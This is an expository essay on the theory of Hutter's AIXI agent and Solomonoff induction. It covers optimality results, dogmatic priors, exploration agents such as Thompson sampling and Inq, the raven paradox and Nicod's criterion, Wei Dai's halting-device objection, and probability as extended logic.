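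None of these parts needs sentences, rules of inference or a theorem prover. When the action "right" gives a reward of 0 in the example, B is ruled out because it would have printed a 1, and AIXI can use this without a statement such as "B is false". Hutter describes the short programs that fit the history as AIXI's knowledge, and says that any classification of the world into kinds of things is implicit in them. Nobody has to write this knowledge in advance, but it can't be looked up as a list of propositions.

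### Claims of optimality

AIXI by definition maximizes expected reward under ξ, but this does not establish how much reward it gets in the true environment, μ. The convergence of ξ to μ helps only partly, because it applies only to the consequences of the actions AIXI actually takes. For example, an agent that always goes left may never learn what reward it would have received by going right.

Two of Hutter's examples show how much harder acting is than predicting. In one, a single action among many earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. If the right action takes 20 bits to describe, an agent may need about a million attempts, since each failure rules out only one candidate. By contrast, for a sequence whose shortest program is 20 bits long, the Solomonoff prior gives wrong symbols a total probability of at most about 14 over all time. For a shortest description of K bits, the possible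 number of errors grows in proportion to K when predicting and to 2^K when acting, and this is true of any agent without inside knowledge.

His other example has two environments and two actions. In one environment, choosing 0 first leads to heaven, a reward of 1 forever, while choosing 1 first leads to hell, a reward of 0 forever. The consequences are reversed in the other environment, so whichever action an agent chooses first, it ends up in hell in one of the two.

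Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. The heaven and hell example shows that no policy can be self-optimizing in all computable environments, so nobody can prove that AIXI is. For narrower classes of environments, Hutter proves that if some policy is self-optimizing in every environment of a class, so is the agent that plans with a mixture over just that class. This result covers repeated games, classification, prediction and bandits (repeated choices among slot machines with unknown payouts). It also covers certain environments in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. But each class has its own agent, and none of them is AIXI, whose mixture covers all computable environments. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes objective guarantees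 as difficult to prove for universal agents, because such agents can't rely on the usual simplifying assumptions.

AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter regarded this as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be optimal.

Another claim uses the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007:

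Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν) over all environments ν,

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in ν. A high score requires doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. Genewein and colleagues still use this measure in 2026 as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound. But the measure is just expected reward under ξ, which AIXI maximizes by definition. AIXI's top score therefore supports its claim to be the most intelligent agent only if the measure itself is convincing.

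Hutter also suggests that one could call AIXI optimal by construction. He compares it to the traditional Bayesian solution for bandits, which assumes a uniform prior over the unknown payout rates and maximizes expected reward. Many people accept this solution as optimal. The comparison is fair, but it relies on agreement about the prior, and AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine.

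### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how badly that choice can turn out. Their main theorem assumes that the possible actions, observations and rewards are finite in number, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the weights given to later rewards have a finite total. Values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any threshold ε greater than zero, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is AIXI's only optimal action after every history that is consistent with π and leaves the value of continuing with π, calculated with ξ, above ε.

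The proof builds the new mixture directly:

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. From the first deviation onwards, it pays 0 forever.
2. Let ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. This is still a universal mixture, because every hypothesis in ξ keeps some positive weight.
3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. No evidence can therefore shift belief between them, and their scaled weights remain 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
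4. Following π is worth more than ε, by assumption.
5. Deviating earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε at 0.01, AIXI assigns a 99 per cent probability to deviation leading to hell, so it never deviates as long as it expects π to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this prior dogmatic because the threat of hell keeps the agent following an arbitrary policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture, by giving each environment a counterpart that punishes deviation and has much greater weight.

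Adding a third hypothesis, C, to the left/right example has the same effect. C is 1 bit long and gives a reward of 0.5 for left until the agent first goes right, then 0 forever after. The scaled weights of C, A and B are now 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. Trying right first is worth (3m − 2)/13, or roughly 0.23m, against 0.5m for staying left. AIXI therefore stays left however long its lifetime is. All three hypotheses predict the same rewards for left, so their weights never change.

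The policy AIXI follows can be quite poor. Leike and Hutter imagine a prediction task that pays 1 for each correct bit, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. Under the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI does no better than this policy, which is worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, AIXI can keep playing the same slot machine forever, provided that machine's average payout is above zero. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI does succeed at prediction if its horizon is a single cycle, because punishment in later cycles then doesn't affect its choice.

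"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. The two must then act differently after some shared history. Another environment can replay that history, then give reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

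The Legg–Hutter score depends on the machine in a similar way. To give AIXI a low score, one can build an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, then give that environment nearly all the weight in a new mixture. Under that mixture, AIXI scores close to 0, while any policy with a different first action scores close to 1. Under another mixture, doing nothing gets almost the highest score. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct another machine, which uses random bits to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All policies then have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

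Leike and Hutter think these machines should count as unnatural, but the test of naturalness that Hutter favoured, a short interpreter on a reference machine, doesn't exclude all of them. The machine that scrambles actions needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, which is a lot for a long-lived agent. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or about ten when ε is one in a thousand. In the other direction, an interpreter for the dogmatic machine needs little more than descriptions of the reference machine, ε and π, so it is also short if π is something like "always go left".

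The theorem shows that dogmatic priors exist, but not that a machine chosen for other reasons would produce one. It still rules out a guarantee that AIXI does well whatever the machine, similar to the guarantee that the error bounds give for prediction. In 2003, Hutter expected AIXI's share of suboptimal decisions to approach zero in every relevant problem. Laurent Orseau later proved that AIXI does not become optimal in all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, one that depends on the choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers still consider AIXI a theoretical gold standard for single agents, but adds that a bad prior can keep it from ever acting optimally and that better exploration can fix this.

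### Agents that explore more

AIXI explores only when it expects exploration to pay within its horizon. Several variants explore more than that, and for these it is possible to prove that they become optimal in any computable environment, whatever positive weight the prior gives it. The proofs use different senses of "become optimal". All of them concern the gap between the best value achievable from the agent's current position and the value of what the agent will actually do:

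- Strong asymptotic optimality: the gap approaches zero with probability one.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of the gap over all cycles so far approaches zero with probability one.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: the expected gap approaches zero.

Weak asymptotic optimality allows infinitely many bad decisions if they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time, and optimality in mean allows them if their probability approaches zero. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. A policy that makes some choices at random has an advantage because it can explore infinitely often but with a probability that approaches zero, such as 1/t in cycle t.

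BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent such as AIXI. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that BayesExp tracks both the reward it expects and the information it could expect to gain by seeking only information. When the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp explores for a full effective horizon, and otherwise it acts as the Bayesian agent would. The threshold shrinks over time, so BayesExp never permanently stops exploring.

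A Thompson sampling agent instead picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for one effective horizon as if it were the true one, and then picks again. In the left/right example, it would pick B one time in five and try right, however short its lifetime. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that such an agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. They also showed that it isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, using an example that resembles a locked door. Because the door may have opened since the last attempt, the agent never stops trying it, though it tries less and less often, and it loses the same amount of reward each time.

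Strong asymptotic optimality remained an open question until *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) described Inq, short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner". Inq considers expeditions of every length, each planned to reveal as much as possible about which environment it is in. At every step it decides whether to continue an expedition, and it is more likely to take the next step the more information it expects to gain. Its prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn. The probability of exploring therefore approaches zero as Inq becomes able to predict the results of any course of action within its horizon.

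| Agent | Sense in which it becomes optimal | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | The effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | In mean, but not strong | None on how fast the horizon grows |
| Inq | Strong | The effective horizon stays bounded |

Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal, though later papers often list it as such. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds a guarantee for AIQI and Self-AIXI, two agents that evaluate actions differently from AIXI. Both are asymptotically ε-optimal, which means that in the long run they come within a small margin ε of the best value.

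These guarantees do not limit how long the agent takes, and the early losses can be large. In a bandit example from Leike and colleagues, with numbers added here for illustration, one slot machine always pays 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 cycles, a Bayesian agent stays with the safe machine and loses about 10 in total compared with the best possible choice, while Thompson sampling searches for the machine that pays 1 and loses about 500.

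Traps are a more serious problem. With hypothesis C among the possibilities, Thompson sampling still picks B one time in thirteen and goes right. This lets the agent escape the dogmatic prior if B is true, but if C is true, it never earns any reward again. Even then it counts as asymptotically optimal, because every action in hell is equally good and the gap is therefore zero. Leike and colleagues obtain a stronger result for environments that allow recovery from mistakes. With suitable discounting, the agent's total loss compared with the best informed policy grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so its average loss per cycle approaches zero.

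Asymptotically optimal agents fare badly where mistakes can be permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume only that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. They prove that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every conceivable event either happens at some point or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it can no longer cause its own destruction even if it tries. This happens because the agent has to keep testing everything, since any untested action might have become the best one.

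Cohen and colleagues propose a less ambitious agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability that it does so approaches zero over time. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. But if the mentor never takes the action "right", Mentee is not guaranteed to learn what reward that action gives.

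## Why AIXI's conclusions stay open to revision

AIXI's definition specifies how every observation changes the weight of every program, so one can check Hutter's claim that all AIXI's inference is tentative. The claim holds for general laws about what AIXI will observe, but not for some negative conclusions or for the assumptions AIXI uses to learn.

### Refuting and confirming a program

If a deterministic program's output differs from the history by even one symbol, its weight becomes zero. It stays zero because new symbols extend the history without removing the mismatch.

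No observation can raise a program's weight to one. Suppose a program p has predicted everything correctly for n cycles. Another program can run p for n cycles and then print something different. It needs only p's code, a description of n and a few fixed instructions, so its weight is at least 2^(−K(n)−c) times that of p, for some constant c. Both programs fit the history, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until their outputs differ.

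Hypotheses that involve chance usually lose weight gradually. A fair coin has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, so twenty heads reduce the weight of "fair coin" relative to "always heads" by a factor of about a million, but not to zero. One tail then eliminates "always heads".

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus had already noticed this asymmetry. He argued that if we examine only some cases, the others may break the law, and that nobody can examine infinitely many. Rathmanner and Hutter take from him the test that a theory of induction should never make a universal generalization completely certain, and the Solomonoff prior passes this test.

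### Doubt after n ones

M gives a 0 after n ones a probability of about 2^(−K(n)). *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains why the probability can't be much higher. Any program that prints n ones and then a 0 can be run alongside a program that prints only ones, and counting the symbols before the outputs differ gives n. The first program therefore describes n, so it can't be much shorter than K(n). A result of Levin's extends this from the shortest such program to the total weight of all of them.

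For most n, 2^(−K(n)) is at most 1/n, and it never falls much below 1/(n (log₂ n)²). Near n = 1,000,000, it therefore usually lies between one in a million and one in 400 million, ignoring constant factors. It is larger for numbers with short descriptions, such as 1,048,576, which is 2^20. If the shortest description of 1,048,576 is ten bits shorter than that of the next number, a 0 is about a thousand times as probable after 1,048,576 ones as after 1,048,577.

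Rathmanner and Hutter point out that people rarely know exactly how many ravens they have seen. Averaging over the possible counts would smooth out these peaks. AIXI has an exact record, so the peaks remain.

These doubts nevertheless have a finite sum. A sequence can have only one first 0, so the probabilities of the possible positions of that 0 add up to at most 1. The doubt after n ones is the probability that the first 0 comes at that point, divided by M(1ⁿ), the probability of n ones. M(1ⁿ) never falls below w, the weight of a program that prints only ones, so the doubts add up to at most 1/w. The logarithmic bound derived earlier is tighter, but this derivation shows that the sum is finite because all the programs that break the pattern, at whatever point, have a limited total weight.

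Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, draws a further conclusion from the same fact. As n grows, M(1ⁿ) keeps falling but stays above w, so it converges to a positive value. Once it is close to that value, even a billion further ones hardly reduce it. The probability that all later symbols are ones therefore also approaches 1.

### Universal laws

Many respectable rules of induction can't do this. One is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After n ravens, all black, it gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being black. The rule follows from Bayes' rule if each raven is an independent draw from a population in which an unknown fraction θ is black, and every value of θ is equally plausible at the start. Laplace applied it to the sun, which he believed had risen 1,826,213 times, and got a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that it would not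 rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it would.

Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next raven is not black after n black ones is 1/(n + 2). The sum of these probabilities, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without bound, so the probability that the next k ravens are all black, (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), falls to zero as k grows. If the supply of ravens is endless, "all ravens are black" therefore has probability zero, however many black ravens have been observed. This happens because the prior spreads belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1 of θ, the chance that a raven is black, which gives the single value θ = 1 a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so the probability stays at zero.

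One could settle for a weaker law, since after 1,000 black ravens the probability that at least 99 per cent of ravens are black is above 99.99 per cent. But someone who reasons this way is also certain that not all ravens are black. The philosopher Patrick Maher proposed assuming a finite number of ravens instead. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that if there are a million ravens and the first 1,000 are black, the probability that all ravens are black is still only 0.1 per cent.

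A better remedy is to put half of the initial belief on θ = 1 and spread the rest evenly:

| After 1,000 black ravens | Even prior | Half the belief on "all black" |
|---|---|---|
| The next raven is not black | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The next million are all black | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| All later ravens are black | 0 | 99.9% |

A single white raven would eliminate the added hypothesis and bring back Laplace's predictions.

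This remedy singles out one value of θ, though there seems to be as much reason to single out 0 and 1/2. Not every number can have positive weight, because there are too many for the total to stay finite. Hutter therefore gives a weight of 2^(−K(θ)) to every θ that a program can compute, which covers any value likely to appear in a scientific hypothesis.

The full universal mixture doesn't require independent draws. The law that all ravens are black becomes the set of all sequences in which no non-black raven appears. Its probability is the total weight of the programs that never print one, which is positive from the start. If the true source is computable and never produces a non-black raven, the probability of the law tends to 1, by a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins.

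AIXI approaches certainty that all ravens are black, but extremely slowly. Leike and Hutter show that the remaining doubt shrinks more slowly than any computable function that approaches zero. This is because the law covers the whole future, including observations whose positions are enormous numbers with short descriptions. For example, a short program can print black ravens until observation number 10^(10^10) and then print a white one, and no earlier observation counts against it. AIXI can therefore be almost certain that the next raven will be black while being noticeably less certain that all ravens are.

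### Ravens, apples and Nicod's criterion

Although the probability of a true law tends to 1, it doesn't have to rise with every observation. The philosopher Jean Nicod proposed that observing an F that is a G always strengthens the belief that all Fs are Gs. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that this criterion has an odd consequence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple is a non-black thing that isn't a raven, so by Nicod's criterion it supports the second statement, and it must therefore also support the claim that all ravens are black.

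*On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) explains that one can either reject Nicod's criterion or accept the conclusion that an apple supports the law that all ravens are black. Rathmanner and Hutter accepted the conclusion. In their view, an apple supports the law far less than a black raven does, because black ravens are a tiny share of all objects. They admitted that nobody had shown that Solomonoff induction assigns degrees of support this way.

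Leike and Hutter instead reject the criterion, because Solomonoff induction violates it. A program is law-abiding if it never prints a non-black raven, and law-breaking if it eventually does. Each observation rules out some programs of both kinds, and belief in the law that all ravens are black falls exactly when the observation removes a larger share of the law-abiding programs' total weight than of the law-breaking programs' total weight.

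They give an example with a specially chosen universal machine. Written with apples, it has these initial weights:

| Program | Weight | Obeys the law? | After a black raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green apples forever | 1/2 | Yes | Refuted |
| Black ravens forever | 1/4 | Yes | Survives |
| One black raven, then white ravens forever | just under 1/4 | No | Survives |

All other programs share the small remainder, so the prior is still universal. The law starts with a probability of about 75 per cent. If the first object is a black raven, the law's probability falls to about 50 per cent, because this observation rules out the apple program, which obeys the law, but hardly any of the programs that break it.

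Other results in the paper hold for every universal machine. They concern computable sequences that contain no non-black ravens but in which things other than black ravens keep appearing. At some point in any such sequence, replacing the next object with a black raven would lower the belief in the law that all ravens are black. By then the prior has learned to predict the sequence, and the unexpected raven would rule out the programs behind those predictions. The share of the remaining programs that break the law always exceeds some fixed fraction, so the law's probability would drop from almost 1 to below a fixed level.

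More surprisingly, the belief falls infinitely often even on a sequence of only black ravens. This happens because a program that prints black ravens for a while and then runs forever without printing anything counts as obeying the law, since it never prints a white one. The next black raven refutes it. Leike and Hutter construct short programs that stop printing at moments with no short description. Few law-breaking programs are refuted at such a moment, because a program that prints a wrong symbol there has to contain a description of the moment. If one rescales M so that its probabilities add up to one, the belief falls only finitely many times on any computable sequence that obeys the law.

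These theorems show that Nicod's criterion is not a general rule of Bayesian reasoning, but the falls in belief may be small, and the belief still tends to 1. If the objects are random draws, the proofs do not determine whether a given observation raises or lowers the belief. Hempel thought the criterion should apply only to someone with no background information. The machine-independent theorems concern observations made after a long history, which is background information, and the example of a first observation depends on a special machine. Hempel's restricted version may therefore hold on more natural machines.

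In an endless sequence of green apples, every apple after some point raises the probability that all ravens are black. The theorem about the rescaled prior applies here because the sequence is computable and contains no non-black ravens. Leike and Hutter's theorem therefore implies the paradoxical conclusion in this case, although they say that Solomonoff induction avoids it. They did refute the general premise from which Hempel derived that conclusion.

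### Conclusions that new data withdraw

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that extra premises never cancel a conclusion. Everyday reasoning is not monotonic, since we conclude that an animal can fly when we learn that it is a bird, but withdraw the conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin.

Solomonoff induction isn't monotonic, because adding observations to the history, without removing any, can reverse a prediction. Suppose that the only hypotheses are "all birds fly", at 6 bits, and "all birds except penguins fly", at 10 bits. After any number of flying gulls and sparrows, the odds are still 16 to 1 in favour of the simpler rule, so the predicted probability that the first penguin will fly is about 94 per cent. Once a penguin has failed to fly, the simpler rule has zero weight, and the prediction is that the next penguin won't fly. The prediction for sparrows doesn't change.

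Probability allows conclusions to be revised because a conclusion can be likely given A and unlikely given A and B together. Each kind of exception adds length to a program, so a rule with many unrelated exceptions starts with a low weight. Rathmanner and Hutter say that Solomonoff induction avoids the problem by not using strict logical syntax. It produces the right pattern of revisions, but researchers who worked on non-monotonic logic also wanted explicit rules that a computer could reason with, and the Solomonoff prior does not supply those.

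### What evidence cannot change

Some of AIXI's conclusions are final. Once the symbol for a white raven appears in the history, the law that no such symbol ever appears permanently has probability zero, so its negation is certain. AIXI can still doubt whether white ravens exist, since it can consider programs in which a faulty camera made a black raven look white, but it has no way to doubt that it received the symbol.

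No observation can count against the probability axioms, Bayes' rule or the choice of universal machine, because none of these is a hypothesis in AIXI's mixture. The fixed machine is less restrictive than it looks, though, because the universal prior of any other machine is a hypothesis in the mixture. Evidence can therefore lead AIXI to predict much as if it had used the other machine from the start, although it still measures program lengths on its own machine.

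The restriction to computable environments is the most serious exception. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning has no rule for how much to believe a theory that a scientist has just thought of. AIXI avoids this problem because its mixture includes every computable hypothesis from the start. But a hypothesis outside the mixture can never enter it, and Rathmanner and Hutter confirm that non-computable environments have a prior of zero. They criticize Laplace's rule for the same defect, insisting that any possible hypothesis, however unlikely, needs a prior above zero.

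In defence, Hutter argues that a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that people can. No known physical system does so, which is a good reason to give non-computable systems a low prior. It doesn't justify a prior of zero, because whether nature is computable is an empirical question, and Hutter himself holds that no answer to such a question is certain.

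### The alien's device

The computer engineer Wei Dai based an objection on this in a 2012 post, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. In the version closest to AIXI, an alien arrives with a device and claims that it solves the halting problem, meaning that it can correctly tell whether any given program will ever stop. No program can print the complete list of right answers, so the hypothesis that the alien is telling the truth has weight zero, even after the device has passed a million tests. Most people would give the claim a small probability at first and a larger one after the tests.

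One commenter replied that Solomonoff induction would learn to use the device anyway. A simple strategy is to predict that a program will run forever if the device answers "never stops", and otherwise to give it a small probability of stopping at each step. One can average this with a fallback strategy in case the alien is lying. The strategy takes the device's answers as input and doesn't need to calculate them, so it is computable and belongs to the mixture. Another commenter pointed out that observers only ever see a finite record of the device's behaviour, and that every finite record has positive probability. AIXI would therefore never face an observation it had ruled out.

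Both replies are right about prediction, and they make the objection much less worrying in practice. AIXI could pay for the device's answers and profit from them even without being able to predict them reliably. It could even give positive probability to the law that nobody ever catches the device in a mistake. A fake device that always answers "it will stop" would satisfy that law, since no finite wait can prove such an answer wrong. But no evidence could ever lead AIXI to believe that the device is right about every program, even though that is a claim about the world.

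Dai's own version is more general and also applies to attempts to fix the problem with a larger class of hypotheses. Suppose induction uses a richer logic that can describe devices that solve the halting problem. The alien can then bring a device that decides every statement of the richer logic. The new theory cannot describe this device, because Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently strong formal system can define truth for its own statements. Any further extension would face another device of the same kind.

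A commenter answered that a probability of zero is correct because the device is impossible. If it could answer every question about the universe, one could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question, and neither answer would be right. Dai replied that his device decides only the statements of one logic. Describing the universe that contains the device may require a stronger logic, so the device doesn't have to answer questions about itself. The commenter conceded that he didn't yet know how to handle this, but thought the difficulty came from Tarski's theorem and not from any particular theory of induction.

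Dai also used a variant of Berry's paradox. For any prior P, "the first object to which P assigns a probability below some absurdly small number" is a short description of an object, so a prior that favours simplicity should have given that object a higher probability. Commenters objected that if P is uncomputable, nobody can use the description to compute the object, so it doesn't count as a short program. Dai answered that some unknown physics might allow a device that finds the object, which leads back to the question of whether nature is computable.

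Dai wanted either a method that gives every such device some positive probability or a principled reason why zero is right, and he had found neither. The objection shows that "all inference is tentative" applies only within a fixed class of hypotheses, though it doesn't show that AIXI would behave badly. Tarski's theorem makes it doubtful that any formal theory could do without such a class.

### Gödel's theorem and fallible machines

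One can set out the argument of Lucas and Penrose that the human mind is not a computer in four steps:

1. Suppose that a mathematician's mind is a computer. Then some formal system F proves exactly the statements that the mathematician can establish.
2. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true statement G that F can't prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F can't prove, which contradicts the first step.

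Hutter's reply, that neither minds nor machines are infallible, applies to the third step. G is true if F is consistent, so the mathematician has to know that F is consistent to see that G is true. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes doesn't know this about the system that describes their own reasoning. If they think F is 99 per cent likely to be consistent, they can be at least that confident of G. But this is not a proof of G, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from reaching the same degree of confidence.

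A defender could limit the argument to what mathematicians accept after careful checking, and claim that they make no mistakes there. The argument must then also assume that this checked mathematics is consistent and that mathematicians can be certain of this. But mathematicians have occasionally accepted faulty proofs for years, and Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic turned out to be inconsistent after he had published them. These assumptions are therefore at least as doubtful as the claim that the mind is a computer.

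So Hutter's reply succeeds as a rebuttal, although it doesn't show that the mind is a computer. It also depends less on AIXI than he suggests. A theorem prover that started from uncertain axioms would be fallible too, so the reply doesn't require a design without deduction. And AIXI itself is not a computer, since no program can calculate its actions. Showing that a machine can be fallible in the way Hutter needs therefore requires an example of a computable agent.

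## Logic as the limit of very small uncertainty

Hutter calls deduction an idealized limit for probabilities extremely close to 1 or 0. This should at least mean that if all the premises of a valid argument have probability 1, so does its conclusion. That alone wouldn't help AIXI much, because AIXI never assigns probability 1 to a general law. Hutter's claim also requires the conclusion's probability to approach 1 as the premises' probabilities do. Most of classical logic behaves this way, provided that there are few enough premises for their total uncertainty to stay small, but some familiar rules about "if" do not.

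### Modus ponens from probabilities

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) starts by asking what someone should think about an argument's conclusion if they know the argument is valid but aren't sure of its premises. For modus ponens, let A be "the battery is flat" and B be "the robot stops", and let the conditional probability P(B | A) stand for "if A then B".

1. P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not A and B), because A is either true or false.
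2. P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), by the definition of conditional probability.
3. P(B) ≥ P(A) × P(B | A), because P(not A and B) can't be negative.

If P(A) and P(B | A) are both 1, then P(B) is 1, which is modus ponens. If both are 0.99, P(B) is between 0.9801 and 0.9901, because the cases where A is false can add at most 0.01. So a little doubt about the premises leads to only a little doubt about the conclusion. But if both are 0.7, P(B) can be as low as 0.49, so two premises that are each probably true can lead to a conclusion that is more likely false than true.

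Modus tollens follows from the same inequality, which can be rearranged to show that P(A) is at most P(B) / P(B | A). If the agent is certain that the robot hasn't stopped, P(B) is 0 and so is P(A). If it is 99 per cent sure and P(B | A) is 0.99, the probability of a flat battery is at most 0.01/0.99, or about 1 per cent.

Probabilities also come to follow truth tables as uncertainty shrinks to zero. In logic, the truth of "A and B" depends only on whether A is true and whether B is true. The probability of "A and B", however, is not generally fixed by the probabilities of A and B. If A and B each have probability 1/2, "A and B" can have any probability from 0 (A is "heads" and B is "tails" on the same toss) to 1/2 (both are "heads" on the same toss). If each has probability 0.99, the probability of "A and B" must lie between 0.98 and 0.99, and if each has probability 1, it must be 1.

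### Probability as extended logic

The idea that logic is a special case of probability is much older than AIXI. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, the physicist Richard Cox (1961) developed an argument he had first published in 1946. Without assuming that degrees of plausibility follow the rules of probability, he asked how they could fit together consistently with Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not".

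Suppose the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible A is and how plausible B would be if A were true. We can build "A and B and C" by joining A and B first or B and C first. Both routes lead to the same statement, so they should give it the same plausibility. With some assumptions about smoothness, this forces the rule for "and" to be multiplication, apart from a possible change of scale. A similar argument about "not" leads to the rule that the probabilities of A and "not A" add to 1.

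Van Horn (2003) describes the result as showing that only systems equivalent to probability theory meet Cox's requirements, and notes that later authors had to spell out some requirements Cox left implicit. Critics have also asked whether a single number can represent a belief at all. Caticha (2009), in *Quantifying Rational Belief*, responds to these criticisms by deriving the sum and product rules as the only consistent way to represent "and" and "or" by numbers, again up to a change of scale. He does not defend Cox's own axioms.

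The physicist E. T. Jaynes made this view of probability widely known. His *Probability Theory* (2003) opens with a policeman who sees a masked man climb out through the broken window of a jewellery shop with a bag of jewellery, and immediately decides that the man is dishonest. This is good reasoning but not deduction, because the man could be the owner, on his way home from a masquerade party without his key, who found that a stone from a passing truck had broken his window. Jaynes wanted a theory that covers both kinds of reasoning.

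The robot illustrates how one theory does both. Suppose the battery is flat with probability 0.1, the robot stops with probability 0.2, and it always stops when the battery is flat. The last column shows what happens if it stops only 99 per cent of the time when the battery is flat.

| What the agent learns | Belief it revises | Before | After, if the rule is certain | After, if the rule is 99% reliable |
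|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battery is flat | The robot stops | 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The robot hasn't stopped | The battery is flat | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| The robot has stopped | The battery is flat | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| The battery isn't flat | The robot stops | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

If the agent learns that the battery is flat, it can infer by modus ponens that the robot has stopped. If it learns that the robot hasn't stopped, it can infer by modus tollens that the battery isn't flat. Classical logic permits no conclusion about the battery from learning that the robot has stopped, or about the robot from learning that the battery isn't flat, and textbooks list both inferences as fallacies. The agent can still use these observations to update its probabilities. For example, learning that the robot has stopped makes a flat battery more likely, though the robot may have stopped for another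 reason.

*Probability Theory As Extended Logic*, a Washington University in St. Louis website that distributes Jaynes's work, describes probability theory as a generalization of Aristotle's logic that reduces to deductive logic when hypotheses are either true or false. This description covers the limiting case, where every probability is 0 or 1, but does not specify how close to those values an agent's probabilities must be before it can safely use deduction.

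### How doubts add up

The uncertainty of a statement is one minus its probability. In a valid argument of any length, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) attributes this theorem to Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966, and describes how the philosopher Ernest Adams built a probabilistic logic on it.

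If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, because the sum counts each case with a false premise at least once.

With ten premises at 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. With a hundred, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the theorem's lower bound falls to 0. The probability can actually be that low, as in a fair lottery with a hundred tickets and exactly one winner. For each ticket, the statement that it will lose has probability 0.99. Together, the hundred statements imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

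The lottery also attains the bound for smaller numbers of premises. The probability that tickets 1 to 10 all lose is exactly 0.90. This happens because no two tickets can both win, so the premises never fail together and their doubts add up in full. If the premises fail independently of one another, or always fail together, the conclusion does better:

| Premises, each at 0.99 | All true, if no two can fail together | All true, if they fail independently | All true, if they fail together |
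|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |

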